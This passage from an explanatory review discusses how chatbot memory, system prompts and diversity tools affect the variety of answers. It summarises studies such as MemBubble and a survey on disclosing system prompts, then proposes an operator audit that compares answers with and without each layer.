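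*PRISM* (2026) trains models to produce variety on demand. A model like this could give varied answers to a request for a story and consistent answers to a question about a drug dose.

### How memory can narrow what each user sees

Some chatbots store what users say and add relevant parts to later requests. Like personal rewriting, this can make answers differ more between users. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how this kind of memory affects the range of answers one user gets.

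The researchers had AI models find lasting preferences in real chatbot conversations and then write new requests on a related subject but for a different purpose. For example, one preference was for writing a certain kind of cloud program in Python. The matching request would ask for a programming language for another job, where Python was one of several reasonable choices. The researchers mixed each conversation with up to 50 unrelated ones to imitate a longer history. They built 1,000 such cases and collected ten answers to each from six models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5. Another model grouped answers that were equivalent for the user's purposes, and the researchers calculated the entropy of the groups.

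| What the model received with the request | Average change in entropy |
|---|---|
| The user's whole history | +2% |
| Notes from MemoryOS | −22% |
| Relevant past conversations | −23% |
| Notes from MemoryBank | −40% |
| Notes from A-Mem | −40% |
| Notes from mem0 | −47% |

On average, the five memory methods reduced entropy by 34.1% relative to answers without any memory. All ten answers were equivalent in about 34% of cases with memory, compared with about 6% without it.

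Since the whole history made little difference on average, the narrowing seems to come from how memory systems select and condense information. The note "prefers Python" is much harder to overlook than a remark buried in 50 conversations. The systems that reduced variety most also tended to give the stored preference more often. The whole history may therefore preserve variety partly because models use it less, in which case it would also do less to suit the user.

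Neither a system prompt asking for diverse answers nor a temperature above 1 made answers much more varied. Rephrasing the request in ten ways helped, but answers with memory were still less varied than answers without it. Longer histories helped more. Adding 100 unrelated conversations reduced the loss caused by MemoryOS from 1.27 distinct answers out of ten to 0.40.

These figures probably overstate the effect on ordinary requests, because Tan and colleagues kept only requests whose answers varied without memory. The unrelated conversations also came from other people, so the histories were less coherent than a real user's.

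The study didn't compare users with one another, so it can't show whether memory makes their answers more alike. Memory could instead make them less alike. Suppose there are four kinds of news story, and each is the favourite of a quarter of users. The table splits the entropy of the stories, in bits, into the part due to differences between users and the part that remains within each user's results.

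| What the news assistant suggests | Total spread | Part that follows users | Spread within one user's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random kind of story | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| The user's favourite 70% of the time | 2 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| The user's favourite every time | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The total spread is the same in every row, but in the last row nobody sees an unfamiliar kind of story. Tan and colleagues give the example of someone who once complained about immigration and later asks for local news. An assistant that remembers the complaint may keep suggesting negative stories about foreigners.

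One untested remedy is to store each preference with its purpose. The assistant could then apply "Python for cloud programs" to similar programs and ask before applying it to anything else.

### Telling people about the layer

Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 English-speaking AI users about system prompts. Of these, 43% knew that such prompts existed, 45% had suspected something of the kind, and 12% had no idea. Although 73% accepted that publishing prompts could create security risks, 89% wanted at least some transparency.

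Most of them (79%) also wanted some influence over the prompts, but only 8% wanted to edit them freely. More wanted to set preferences (20%), choose from ready-made options (15%) or have the prompt adapt automatically (14%). One participant worried about harming output quality.

Publishing a prompt doesn't change any answers by itself. Settings can restore differences between users, but only for the few people who change them. The survey measured what people said they wanted, which may differ from what they would do. Neumann and colleagues suggest giving users a short summary of the prompt's priorities, with the full details in the settings.

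Neumann and colleagues say that some jurisdictions require AI vendors to disclose system prompts for compliance, and they cite the EU's code of practice for AI as an example of government pressure for disclosure. But vendors may only have to show the prompt to a regulator or a government customer, so ordinary users might still never see it.

### Showing people which answers are common

The tool in *Seeing the Hivemind* shows users how ordinary an answer is. It generates 12 answers to a request and plots them on a map, with a yellow zone where they cluster. Users can add their own draft to the map and move a slider to get an answer further from the cluster. To produce that answer, the tool steers the model away from words that a weaker model would also choose and from phrases that recur in the 12 answers.

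In automated tests, the strong setting increased the distance from the typical answer by 85% to 167%, depending on the task, and reduced common phrases by 43% to 95%. The answers also became somewhat less relevant to the request. In the user study, the 16 participants rated answers from the strong setting more useful (3.60 against 3.10 out of 5) and more coherent (3.92 against 3.48) than ordinary ones.

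The map was less successful. Before the researchers explained it, only four participants understood that the yellow zone showed common answers, and six thought it showed the best ones. People who make that mistake might move towards common answers, making their work more alike. A plain label such as "common answers" might prevent this.

The slider controls how unusual an answer is but not in what way, so the tool mainly makes answers more varied. The map could do more to help answers reflect differences between users if it helps people notice and say what they don't want. However, the study didn't test this, because participants rated finished answers instead of using the tool for their own writing. Generating 12 extra answers for every request would also be expensive for a product with a billion users.

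### An audit that an operator could run

None of these tests measured whether a shared layer made different users' results more or less alike. An operator could find out by running the same users' requests with and without the layer.

The operator might recruit 200 people, half chosen at random from its users and half from groups the default may serve badly, such as people writing in a second language. Everyone would do the same ten tasks, including a toast, a short story, a request for advice and a few factual questions. They should write the requests in their own words, because a layer may treat short and long messages differently. They would describe what they wanted after sending each request but before seeing any answers, because being asked earlier might lead them to put more detail into their requests than usual.

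The system would then answer each request five times with the layer and five times without it, for 20,000 answers in total. The model and its settings should otherwise stay the same. To remove a rewriter, the operator sends the main model the user's own words. For a system prompt, the operator removes only the lines it wants to test and leaves the safety rules in place. For a router, the operator sends all the requests to one model, then repeats this with each of the other models.

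To measure spread, the operator turns the answers into vectors. For each task, let B be the average squared distance between answers to different users, and W the average squared distance between answers to the same user. Then

variation between users = (B − W) / 2

random variation = W / 2

If the layer reduces both B and W by the same amount, it has removed only random variation. If B stays the same but W rises, random variation has replaced differences between users.

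B − W also includes differences unrelated to what people want, so the operator needs a second test. A judge reads one user's description of what they wanted, then sees two answers to the same task, one written for that user and one for somebody else, and picks the better fit. Guessing would be right half the time, so if the layer discards what users want, the judges' accuracy should fall towards 50%.

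To measure quality, the operator would show users two unlabelled answers in random order, one made with the layer and one without it, and ask which they would rather use. The operator would also check the factual answers for accuracy.

If the judges are right 75% of the time without the layer and 65% with it, about 325 independent judgements per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The audit provides up to 2,000, but judgements about the same person's requests aren't independent, so the operator should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole users.

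| Spread with the layer | Judges' accuracy | Users prefer | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Unchanged | Answers with the layer | It removes random variation that users don't miss |
| Unchanged | Falls | Answers without it | It replaces users' wishes with random details |
| Falls | Falls | Answers without it | It pulls users towards a shared default |
| Falls | Falls | Answers with the layer | It improves quality but makes answers less personal |
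| Rises | Unchanged | Neither | It only adds spread |

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) suggests that answers should vary as much as people's valid preferences do. The descriptions users give in the audit would show how much preferences vary for each task. If 40% of users want a funny toast and only 5% of the toasts are funny, the toasts vary too little.

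The operator can test a remedy by adding another condition to the audit, such as the rewriter plus the user's original words. For a memory system, the operator should check W separately, because memory could improve the judges' accuracy while narrowing what each person sees. Since a system prompt can change in minutes, the operator could run a smaller version of the audit before releasing each edit.
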